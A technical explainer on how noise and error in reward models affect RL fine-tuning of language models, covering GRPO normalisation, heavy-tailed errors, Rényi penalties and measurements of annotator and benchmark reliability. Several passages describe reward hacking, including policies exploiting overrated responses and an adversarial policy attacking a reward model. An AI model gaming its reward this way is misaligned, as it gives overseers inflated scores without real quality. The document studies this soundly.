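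Other errors are score noise, meaning they follow no feature that the policy can learn. For example, a reward model might overrate one phrasing of a sentence and underrate another for no reason that carries over to other sentences. The average product of these errors with ∇ log π is close to zero, so they hardly change the expected update, but they make each update less reliable. Training then needs more responses to make the same progress.

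A frozen reward model always gives the same text the same score, so averaging repeated scores of a response removes none of the error. When a judge samples its assessment, averaging m runs divides the variance of the random error by m but does not reduce systematic errors, such as a bias toward a confident tone.

With a frozen reward model, the randomness comes from the policy sampling different texts. If the errors on different texts are unrelated, they partly cancel in the weight updates, and the noise in an average over N responses shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This cancellation depends on the policy rarely repeating itself. Once a prompt has only a few likely responses, the same texts recur across updates with the same errors, so errors that acted as noise early in training can become systematic, and the policy can learn to prefer the overrated texts.

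Noise that averages to zero still moves the weights. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) shows that when updates consist only of independent noise, the expected squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the weights have typically drifted about 100 times the length of one step, compared with 10,000 times if every step had gone in the same direction.

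### How closely the measured advantage follows the true one

Let V be the variance of true value across the policy's responses to one prompt, and t the variance of the noise. Suppose the noise is independent of true value and of the noise on other responses. Before any division, the measured advantage of response i is

(v_i − mean of v) + (e_i − mean of e),

with both means taken over the group. The first bracket is the true advantage relative to the same group. In a group of G responses, the two brackets have variances of V · (G − 1)/G and t · (G − 1)/G. They are uncorrelated, so the covariance between the measured and the true advantage is the variance of the first bracket alone. The factor (G − 1)/G cancels, which leaves

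correlation = V / √(V · (V + t)) = √(V / (V + t)).

| Noise compared with true spread (standard deviations) | Correlation | Share of the measured variance that is noise |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.89 | 20% |
| Equal | 0.71 | 50% |
| Twice as large | 0.45 | 80% |
| Five times as large | 0.20 | 96% |
| Ten times as large | 0.10 | 99% |

The same noise can therefore do little harm on one prompt and great harm on another. If the four explanations of the blue sky have true values of 1.3, 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1, then V = 0.25, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.86. On a prompt whose true values spread only a tenth as widely, the same noise gives a correlation of 0.16.

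Even with a correlation of 0.86, the reward model often misranks close pairs. The noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 · √2, or 0.42. If that noise is normally distributed, the reward model would put C above B about 32% of the time, but D above A about once in 2,000 times.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many more responses are needed when scores are noisy. If the size of ∇ log π is unrelated to a response's value, noise multiplies the variance of the gradient estimate by about (V + t)/V. Matching the precision of noiseless scores then takes about twice as many responses when V and t are equal, and 26 times as many when the noise's standard deviation is five times that of the true values. This factor tends to rise during training because V falls as the policy settles on similar responses to a prompt, while the reward model's noise need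 not fall with it.

### What division does to a near-tie

Dividing all advantages in a group by the same number doesn't change their correlation with the true ones. It does change how much noise the prompt adds to the batch. Without division, the noisy part of an advantage has a standard deviation of about √t on every prompt, and the part due to true value has √V. A prompt with nearly equal responses contributes little signal and an ordinary amount of noise. In large groups, GRPO divides both parts by √(V + t), so they become

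√(V / (V + t)) for true value and √(t / (V + t)) for noise.

As V approaches zero, the noisy part approaches 1, the full size of a normalised advantage.

If four equally good responses score 2.03, 1.98, 2.05 and 1.94, all the differences between the scores are error. The scores have a mean of 2.00 and a standard deviation of 0.043. A second group, with scores of 3.0, 1.0, 2.5 and 1.5, has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.79.

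| Group | Scores | Advantages without division | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 2.03, 1.98, 2.05, 1.94 | +0.03, −0.02, +0.05, −0.06 | +0.70, −0.46, +1.16, −1.39 |
| Clear differences | 3.0, 1.0, 2.5, 1.5 | +1.0, −1.0, +0.5, −0.5 | +1.26, −1.26, +0.63, −0.63 |

The reward model's scores imply that people would prefer the best response to the worst 53% of the time in the first group and 88% in the second. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives the two groups equal weight in the policy update. Dr. GRPO skips this division, so the first group's advantages stay about 18 times smaller than the second's.

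This matters more when a batch contains more near-ties. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the batch has two prompts. The true values of the first prompt's responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second prompt's responses are all equally good. The noise from the second prompt is a fifth the size of the signal from the first, but dividing each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its scores makes them almost the same size.

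Programs often add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is large enough, it also shrinks the advantages in near-ties. Adding 0.01 to the variance before taking the square root reduces the largest positive advantage in the near-tie from 1.16 to 0.46, but the largest in the other group only from 1.26 to 1.25. A constant of one millionth would barely change either advantage. To choose a useful value, a developer must know roughly how large the reward model's noise is, and the right value changes with the scale of the scores.

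### A floor under the variance

Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that noise causes in GRPO's updates. They assume that a reward is the sum of an average that depends on the prompt and response, and noise that has a mean of zero for every response. The variance of the noise may differ between prompts but not between responses to one prompt. Their version of GRPO subtracts the exact expected reward and divides by the exact standard deviation, where a real program would estimate both from the group. With K independent responses, and in the notation above, the expected squared error of the gradient estimate for one prompt is at least

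(1/K) · [t / (V + t)] · average of ‖∇ log π‖².

The proof splits each response's contribution to the gradient estimate, its advantage times ∇ log π, into a noise-free part and the noise times ∇ log π. Because the noise averages to zero for every response, the noise term is uncorrelated with the rest of the estimate, so its variance adds to the total. For one response, the added variance is t times the average of ‖∇ log π‖². Averaging over K independent responses divides it by K, and dividing the advantages by √(V + t) divides it by V + t.

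The paper describes this floor as growing in inverse proportion to the reward variance, all else being equal. But the reward variance is V + t, which includes the noise, so the fraction can't exceed 1. With t = 0.01, it rises from 0.04 when V is 0.25 to 1 when V is 0, a factor of 26. This is the same effect that produces full-size noise in a near-tie, here measured for the whole gradient.

A companion theorem gives an upper bound on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the length of the true gradient divided by the typical error of its estimate. For G responses, the published bound is √G · √((V + t)/t). It never falls below √G, even on a prompt where all responses are equally good and there is no signal. The same proof gives a tighter bound of √(G · V/t), because noise adds nothing to the expected gradient and so only V belongs in the numerator. For eight responses and noise with ten times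 the standard deviation of the true rewards, the published bound is 2.8 and the tighter one is 0.28.

In both theorems, noise is whatever varies when the prompt and response stay fixed. A frozen reward model has no such variation, so t and the floor are both zero, a case the paper calls vacuous. The results apply to learned scores only if one treats the errors on different texts as random draws, which is reasonable for a policy that seldom repeats itself but less so for one that often does. The paper's experiments use rewards from puzzles, mathematics problems and other tasks, where the environment can introduce randomness.

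In one of those experiments, the researchers trained a model to cross a simulated frozen lake, where the ice sometimes sends it in an unintended direction, and updated only on prompts with high reward variance. This worked better than using all prompts when up to half of the movement was random, but not when 80% to 100% was. The split between V and t matters because selecting for high V + t favours prompts with informative differences only if noise isn't the main source of the variance.

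### Noise through the baseline

A response's advantage also depends on the errors in the other responses' scores, because the baseline is their average. This is easiest to work out for the leave-one-out baseline of RLOO, which averages the other G − 1 scores. The response's own score has a variance of V + t. The baseline adds (V + t)/(G − 1), partly from noise and partly from the luck of which responses the policy happened to produce. Measured against the policy's exact expected value instead of the group's mean, the true advantage has a correlation with the measured one of

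√(V / (V + t)) · √((G − 1)/G).

The second factor is 0.71 in groups of two, 0.87 in groups of four, 0.94 in groups of eight and 0.99 in groups of 64. It is the same when the baseline is the full group mean, because the two kinds of advantage differ only by a constant factor. Large groups remove nearly all the noise that comes through the baseline. They don't change the first factor, because each response keeps its own error whatever the group size. A larger group still helps the update as a whole, because the update averages over more responses.

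An error of Δ in one score moves the baseline, which is the group mean, by Δ/G. Before any division, every other advantage in the group moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose the reward model overrates explanation C by 0.8 in a group of four. The group mean rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so B's advantage falls from +0.1 to −0.1 even though its score is still 0.7. In a group of 64, the same error would shift the mean by only 0.0125.

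A critic learns from the scores of many earlier responses, so the error in any single score has little effect on its predictions. The critic's prediction errors replace the group's sampling noise, and they persist until further training corrects them.

### One outlying score

When the program also divides by the standard deviation, a large error does more than shift the other advantages. It brings them closer together. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, derive what happens when a single score in a group is wrong by an amount Δ. The variance of the group changes from σ² to

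σ² + 2Δ · (s_j − mean)/G + Δ² · (G − 1)/G²,

where s_j is the affected score before the error. For large Δ the last term dominates, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to Δ, and the differences between the other responses shrink towards zero. If the reward model overrates D, the worst explanation of the blue sky, the GRPO advantages change as follows.

| Error in D's score | A | B | C | D |
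|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.40 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| +5 | −0.31 | −0.64 | −0.76 | +1.71 |
| +50 | −0.56 | −0.58 | −0.59 | +1.73 |

An error of 5 is enough to make the update push against A, the best response. At 50, the update hardly distinguishes A from C. As the error grows, the outlier's advantage approaches √(G − 1), and every other advantage approaches −1/√(G − 1). In a group of 64, the limits are 7.9 and −0.13. After division by the standard deviation, the outlier therefore gets a stronger push in a larger group, and the correctly scored responses still end up with nearly equal advantages.

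The cap is useful because it prevents a wildly wrong score from producing an unlimited update. Without division, D's advantage in the last row would be 36.8, and that one response could dominate the batch's update. The gap between A and C would remain 0.8, but that would be tiny by comparison.

It may seem that a more robust baseline, such as the median, would solve the problem. Li and colleagues show that it can't do so alone. As long as all responses in a group share one divisor, either the divisor stays moderate and the outlier's advantage grows without limit, or the divisor grows with the outlier and the other advantages vanish. Their method therefore also compresses large deviations before computing the divisor. A deviation u from the robust baseline becomes

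u / √(1 + (u/κ)²),

which is close to u for small deviations and never exceeds κ in size.

With an error of 5, the median as a simple stand-in for their baseline, and κ set to 1, the advantages of A, B, C and D are 0.50, −0.50, −0.78 and 1.70. A gets a positive push again, and most of the difference between A and C returns. D still gets the strongest push, because compression limits the effect of an extreme score but doesn't correct the score. A response that really was outstanding would lose some of its lead in the same way.

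### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

The group formulas limit how far one response can push the policy in one update. Over a whole training run, the KL penalty may or may not stop the policy from shifting toward responses with extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

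A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding h falls more slowly than any exponential function of h. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. By the theorem, if the reward has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean under the reference model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

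The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold h, and let q be the probability that a response from the reference model scores above it. Raise that probability to c/h for some constant c, keeping the relative probabilities within the high-scoring responses and within the rest unchanged. The responses above the threshold score at least h and occur a fraction c/h of the time, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

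(c/h) · log(1/q).

With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than any multiple of h, so the penalty goes to zero as h increases while the gain remains. With an exponential tail, log(1/q) is proportional to h, so the penalty stays constant. With a normal tail, the penalty grows as h increases.

The table compares a power law, where the chance of exceeding h is 1/h³, with an exponential tail, where it is e^(−h). In both cases c is 10, so the average reward rises by at least about 10 points.

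| Threshold | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

A second theorem shows that the average of a light-tailed quantity can't move far when the KL divergence is small. So if the extreme scores come from error and true value has a light tail, the average score can grow without limit as the divergence approaches zero, while the average true value ends up no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

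If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, optimising the scores still raises true value. Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(s/β), which equals exp(v/β) · exp(e/β), where v is true value and e is the error. Because v and e are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of v, so average true value rises as much as it would with perfect scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that this average grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided true value has no upper limit. The penalised objective has an optimum for very small β only if the error's tails fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do.

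If v and e are independent and normal with variances V and t, the optimum raises the average true value by exactly V/β and the average error by exactly t/β. The fraction of the score gain that is real is therefore V/(V + t), which equals the squared correlation between measured and true advantage. With this kind of noise, the score rises more than the true value, but the true value keeps rising as β falls.

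The difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error doesn't depend on the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value of the selected responses returns to the average for all responses as the threshold rises, because nearly every extreme score is due to an extreme error. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the average true value rises without limit.

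Training won't necessarily produce a bad policy just because one exists. In the first row of the table, the reference model produces a response above the threshold once in a billion samples, so an algorithm that learns from sampled responses would probably never encounter one unless smaller errors first moved the policy in that direction. The authors also expect that ordinary training with a penalty would more likely increase both the score and the divergence than settle near zero divergence. They are more worried about programs that hold the KL divergence near a target. Once scores are very high, such a program can increase them further by making the errors more extreme, even if the remaining responses get worse as a result.

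#### How heavy the tails are

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts sampled from Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

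Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, and was extremely unlikely under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points. Under the power law, by contrast, a divergence of only 0.15 raised the average by at least 10 points.

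These measurements make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models, but they don't rule it out. They describe the tail of the whole score, so the tail of the error has to be inferred, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The theorem about light tails also requires error to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. Earlier experiments at OpenAI found that true quality eventually fell as optimisation continued, which independent light-tailed error can't explain.

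An example from the paper shows that the guarantee can fail even when the error is light-tailed and averages to zero at every level of true value. True value has a normal distribution with variance 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but adds normal noise with variance 4 to the scores of middling ones, with true values between −1 and 1. Extremely high scores then come mostly from middling responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores doesn't produce ever better responses. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the selected responses' average true value. The limit should be 1, because the better middling responses need smaller errors to reach a given score, but the paper's conclusion that improvement stops is right.

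#### A different penalty

One way to remove heavy tails is to bound the scores, for example with a sigmoid. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can discard real information when true value is itself heavy-tailed, as with financial returns. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, keep the scores and replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence,

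D_α = [1 / (α − 1)] · log E_π[(π/π_ref)^(α − 1)],

where the order α is greater than 1. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a policy can make a few responses enormously more likely at little cost. For α = 2, the Rényi divergence averages the ratio itself and takes the logarithm afterwards, which makes the same change expensive. In the power-law example, the policy that cost 0.15 at a threshold of 1,000 now costs 11.5. At a threshold of 1,000,000, the cost rises to 18.4, where the KL divergence had fallen to 0.0003.

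The best policy also has a different form. With a KL penalty, probabilities grow exponentially with the score. With a limit on the Rényi divergence, they are normally proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · (s − threshold)^(1/(α − 1))

for responses above a threshold and zero for those below it. At α = 2, a response 10 points above the threshold gains ten times as much relative probability as one that is 1 point above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would gain about 8,100 times as much.

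Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi divergence limits how much the average score can increase. They assume that the probability of a deviation larger than h is at most 2 · exp(−(h/K)^θ) for some scale K. A θ of 2 corresponds to normal tails, and values below 1 allow heavy ones. The bound grows roughly as the divergence to the power 1/θ, so heavier tails permit larger gains. Power laws don't satisfy this assumption, but if the scores have a finite variance, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the gain to their standard deviation under the reference model times √(exp(D₂) − 1), where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2.

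This guarantee prevents the score from growing without limit at a small divergence, but it doesn't ensure that any of the permitted gain is a real improvement. If the error follows a feature that the policy can learn, all of that gain can still come from the feature.

The paper tests the penalty on deliberately heavy-tailed scores. The researchers raised the size of each score from a small reward model to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, kept its sign, and used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results. The transformation preserves the order of the responses but exaggerates the extremes. A stronger reward model, not used in training, provided the gold reward. With the KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it levelled off.

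All of these runs used β = 1. Because the Rényi divergence increases with its order, the same β restrains the policy more at higher orders. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger penalty, which a larger β would also provide under the KL divergence.

In a second experiment, the extreme scores came from the reward model itself. The researchers trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it token numbers directly, without the prompt, which can give nonsense very high scores. With the KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail, and the rating from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the tail was lighter and the separate rating reached a plateau. The attack bypasses the normal way of passing text to a reward model, so it is better evidence that extreme scores exist than that ordinary training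 would reach them.

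## How noisy reward models are: the measurements

The harm from score noise depends on how large the noise is relative to the differences in true value between responses. Researchers can't observe either quantity directly, so they compare a reward model's scores with human labels, other reward models' scores, or answers that someone has checked, and each comparison introduces its own errors.

### How often annotators agree

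Two people who see the same pair of responses often choose differently. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives agreement rates of 76% for OpenAI's annotators and 63% for Anthropic's, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. As *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out, OpenAI chose its labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers, so the 76% doesn't show how often a model's users would agree.

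Disagreement between annotators limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If every pair is equally contested and a fraction p of people prefer the more popular response, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 63% then implies that p is 0.755, so a perfect reward model would match a single annotator's choice 75.5% of the time. The agreement rate would also be 63% if people were evenly split on 74% of the pairs and unanimous on the rest, but a perfect reward model would then match only 63% of the choices. Other distributions of disagreement give limits between 63% and 75.5%.

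In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons. The model matched 69.25% of the labels in the test set. If annotators agree on 63% of such comparisons, this score is within the range for a perfect reward model, so we can't treat the remaining 31% as the model's error rate.

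Random errors in the labels shrink the gaps between scores. Suppose 90% of people prefer one response, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If a fifth of the annotators answer at random, the observed share falls to 82% and the gap to 1.5, though the order of the two responses stays the same. With limited data, random answers also make the fitted scores less precise. Errors that many annotators share, such as a liking for longer text, don't cancel out, so the reward model learns them as systematic errors.

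*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels don't record a preference. Survey researchers found in the 1960s that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. An annotator may likewise have no opinion about two responses and pick one anyway, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. Others have stable opinions but understand the task differently. For example, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

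Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistency may not explain the entire 18.6%, because a smaller panel can change close verdicts by chance. But they report that the inconsistency leans in one direction, so more labels from the same people would not average it out. Harm is a contested subject, and they expect steadier preferences when one response is clearly better than the other.

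### What an estimated noise ratio counts

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many labels in five public datasets are wrong. The estimates come from Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags labels to which a model assigns low probability.

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | What people or models judged | Samples | Flagged |
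|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | Severity of harm | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | Helpfulness of one response | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | Quality of one response | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | Which of two responses is better | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | Which of two responses is better | 355,456 | 47.77% |

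A flag is a model's estimate, and it can mark honest disagreement as error. If 70% of people prefer one response, the labels from the other 30% are improbable but not mistaken. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values among the reasons careful annotators disagree.

The high ratios for HH-RLHF and SHP may also come from the format of the input data. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from one response at a time, and their 321,600 samples are about twice the 160,000 training comparisons that Peng and colleagues count in HH-RLHF. Each response therefore probably appeared separately, labeled "chosen" or "rejected". In the blue-sky example, explanation B would be "rejected" next to A and "chosen" next to C. Both labels are correct, but a model that sees B alone cannot assign a high probability to both.

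The accuracy figures are another reason to doubt that 39% of the HH-RLHF labels are wrong. If that many labels had been reversed at random, no reward model could match more than 61% of the labels on average. The reward model of Peng and colleagues matched 69%, as did an earlier one from the OpenAssistant project. With 39% of the labels wrong, the models could reach 69% only if many of the wrong labels followed a pattern that they had learned.

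A dataset with a low ratio can still have bad labels. If a language model consistently gives high scores to confident but false answers, those scores are easy to predict, so a program that looks for improbable labels will not flag them. The 6% for UltraFeedback therefore leaves out the systematic errors that policy training can exploit.

### How scores differ between tasks and responses

A reward model can rank responses well and still score different tasks on different scales. Peng and colleagues trained one on Chinese comparisons covering a wide range of tasks and plotted the mean and standard deviation of its scores for each task. The means differed markedly. Code generation and question answering had visibly different distributions, although the researchers had expected them to be similar.

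These plots mix each prompt's arbitrary offset with any real difference in response quality. The plotted standard deviations also cover all prompts in a task, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation among responses to a single prompt, which can be much smaller.

The same researchers checked how well score gaps predicted the labels. In a well-calibrated reward model, a response that scores 2 points higher than another wins 88% of the time. Their model was overconfident in most cases, meaning that higher-scoring responses won less often than the gaps implied. The expected calibration error, which is the average difference between predicted and observed win rates, was 4.7 percentage points on HH-RLHF and 5.35 on the Chinese data. Under a fixed KL penalty, gaps that are too wide have the same effect as setting the penalty's coefficient, β, too low.

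Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace extreme scores to the length of the reward model's last hidden state vector. The score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so doubling the vector's length doubles the score, apart from any constant the head adds. The Bradley-Terry loss falls as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses widens, and longer vectors can widen that gap. Hong and colleagues found that the lengths varied too much, and they consider this the main reason reward models overfit. Adding a regularisation term that pulls the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero reduced the variation and made the reward models more robust.

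### Training the reward model again

If two reward models trained on the same data give different scores, some of the difference must be error. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) compared ten sets of scores for the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons. The median variance of a response's ten scores was above 3.8 in every part, or a standard deviation of about 2 points.

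A constant offset between the scorers would be harmless, so they also measured the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, which an offset doesn't change. The gap varied substantially too, so offsets can't be the only cause, but differences in scale could be. If one scorer's numbers are twice another's, their gaps differ even though both rank every pair the same way, and GRPO's division would remove the difference.

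To make the ten scorers, Banerjee and colleagues trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B, froze everything except its last layer, and attached nine more output heads. All ten heads therefore used the same hidden states. Fully separate models could also have learned different hidden states, so the experiment may understate how much such models would disagree.

It may also overstate the disagreement, because the heads were trained too briefly to move far from their starting weights. Training ran for 2,060 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.00001 and then declined. With the optimiser used, a weight typically moves by at most the learning rate in each step, which adds up to at most about 0.01 over the run. The usual random starting weights that Hong and colleagues describe have a standard deviation of 0.022 for a head of this size. If the nine added heads started that way, part of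 their disagreement came from their random starting weights.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares reward models trained with five random seeds, which set random choices such as the starting weights. Their overall scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, varied by about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. The variation reached 0.072 on one measure, which the paper attributes to sensitivity in distinguishing subtly different responses. These subtle differences matter when a reward model grades a group of similar responses from a policy.

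Reward models can have stable accuracy even when their scores vary. Two models that each get 75% of the test prompts right can make their mistakes on entirely different prompts, so that exactly one of them is right on half the test. Score spreads also aren't comparable between models, because models use different scales. A standard deviation of 2 points would be larger than the gap between Starling's average score for ordinary responses and the highest score Kwa and colleagues found in their search.

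### When the policy moves away from the training data

All these measurements use texts that existed before policy training began. Errors can grow during training, because the policy increasingly produces responses that the reward model overrates.

Hong and colleagues test reward models in four settings: on familiar prompts with responses from familiar language models, on new prompts, on responses from new language models, and on both together. In their synthetic tests, a stronger reward model supplies the labels, so human disagreement can't cause a drop in accuracy. Their regularisation term improved robustness in all four settings. But responses from an unfamiliar language model are an easier test than responses from a policy trained against the reward model, because they haven't been optimised to exploit it.

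Peng and colleagues used their 7-billion-parameter reward model to train a 176-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 100 steps. The reward rose, but the policy's win rate against its starting version fell, as judged by GPT-4. On a set of 1,704 examples chosen to test whether it had kept earlier skills, the final policy won 16.9% of comparisons and lost 29.3%. The researchers blame both reward hacking and forgetting, so the losses don't measure reward model error alone.

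Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Flip Side of RLHF* that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable on the responses the policy now produces most often. To counter this, they keep training the reward model on those responses. A second output predicts the average score for each prompt. They treat responses that score above this prediction as good examples and those below it as bad ones. In early updates, they leave out responses that score close to the prediction.

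The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and it improved on every benchmark. Since the reward model graded its own training examples, the gain didn't come from new human judgements. The gain fits the idea that fresh responses expose weaknesses, but extra training might also have sharpened what the reward model had already learned. The benchmarks use fixed responses, so the gain doesn't measure how much accuracy on the policy's own responses had fallen.

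### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The table shows results, in percent, for four of the graders tested.

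| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

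The Skywork grader, a classic reward model, had the highest average. The other three are language models acting as judges, and newer ones may do better. Accuracy varied widely between domains. Skywork's model nearly always recognised an answer that stayed on topic, but it was right on only 66.3% of the prompts with precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u". Only 160 prompts test such instructions, so sampling error alone could shift that figure by about 7 points either way.

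To pass a prompt, a reward model must score the correct response above all three others, so it can fail a third of the prompts while misranking fewer than a third of the pairs. If the three comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 87% would produce a score of 66%. The comparisons aren't fully independent because they all use the correct response's score, so the actual pairwise accuracy is probably somewhat lower.

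Accuracy also depends on how far apart the test responses are in quality. With the noise assumed earlier for the blue-sky explanations, a reward model would score nearly 100% on a benchmark of pairs like A and D, and about 68% on one of pairs like B and C. Malik and colleagues create many of the wrong responses by telling a model to introduce factual errors or by changing the question. For factuality, they keep only labels on which two language models agree. Both steps favour responses that differ more clearly than a policy's own responses may.

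The Ties domain comes closer to testing what matters when a reward model scores a group of responses. Its prompts have several equally correct answers, such as "red" and "green" for "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for keeping the differences among correct answers smaller than the gap to the incorrect ones. The second condition roughly tests whether noise is smaller than signal. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of the model in the table, scored 96.6% on Focus but only 67.4% on Ties.

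Outside that domain, accuracy ignores the size of score gaps. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but changes the optimum under a KL penalty. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a ranking stays the same when the prompt is reworded. *RMGAP* (2026) introduces a measure that counts a reward model as consistent only if it ranks the responses identically for three paraphrases of a prompt. The measure is strict, since swapping two nearly equal responses counts as much as reversing the entire order.

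Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 predicts its performance in best-of-N selection better than its performance in PPO. When 113 reward models were each used to pick the best of 16 responses, the correlation between their scores and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. In PPO, most reward models with scores between 49.8% and 68.5% led to similar policies. Some with high scores did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

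### Language-model graders

The accuracy of a language-model judge reflects both its consistent errors and the randomness of its written assessments. Malik and colleagues prompted each judge in two ways, to choose the best of four responses and to rate each response separately, and reported the better result. GRPO needs a number for each response, such as a rating, and a judge that chooses reliably may still give inconsistent ratings.

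Scoring the same response repeatedly separates the random part of the noise from the rest. If one response gets 7, 8, 7 and 6 on four runs, the variation comes from the judge. Banerjee and colleagues instead prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 for a range of likely opinions about a text's style on a scale from 1 to 100, and assumed that every value in the range was equally likely. A range from 60 to 80 then implies a standard deviation of 5.8 points. This is the language model's estimate of how much people disagree, so it can't replace a measurement of how much the judge's own scores vary.

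Averaging several judgements helps only with errors that differ between them. If each judgement has error variance t, and the errors of any two have correlation c, the average of m judgements has variance

t · [c + (1 − c)/m].

If the judgements' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four judgements reduces the variance by 37.5%, and averaging more can't reduce it by more than half. Different judges may share fewer errors than repeated runs of one judge, but judges trained on similar data can still be biased towards the same kinds of answer.

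Ties can be frequent when a judge has few verdicts to choose from. In the main test of Peng and colleagues, GPT-4 called 74.7% of the comparisons between the PPO policy and its starting version a tie. This figure isn't a tie rate for a numerical scale, because the judge compared pairs and 100 steps of training may have changed many responses very little. As a rough example of a numerical scale, suppose a judge gives 40% of responses a 7, 40% an 8, 10% a 6 and 10% a 9. Two responses drawn at random then tie 34% of the time, and all four in a group get the same score about 5% of the time.

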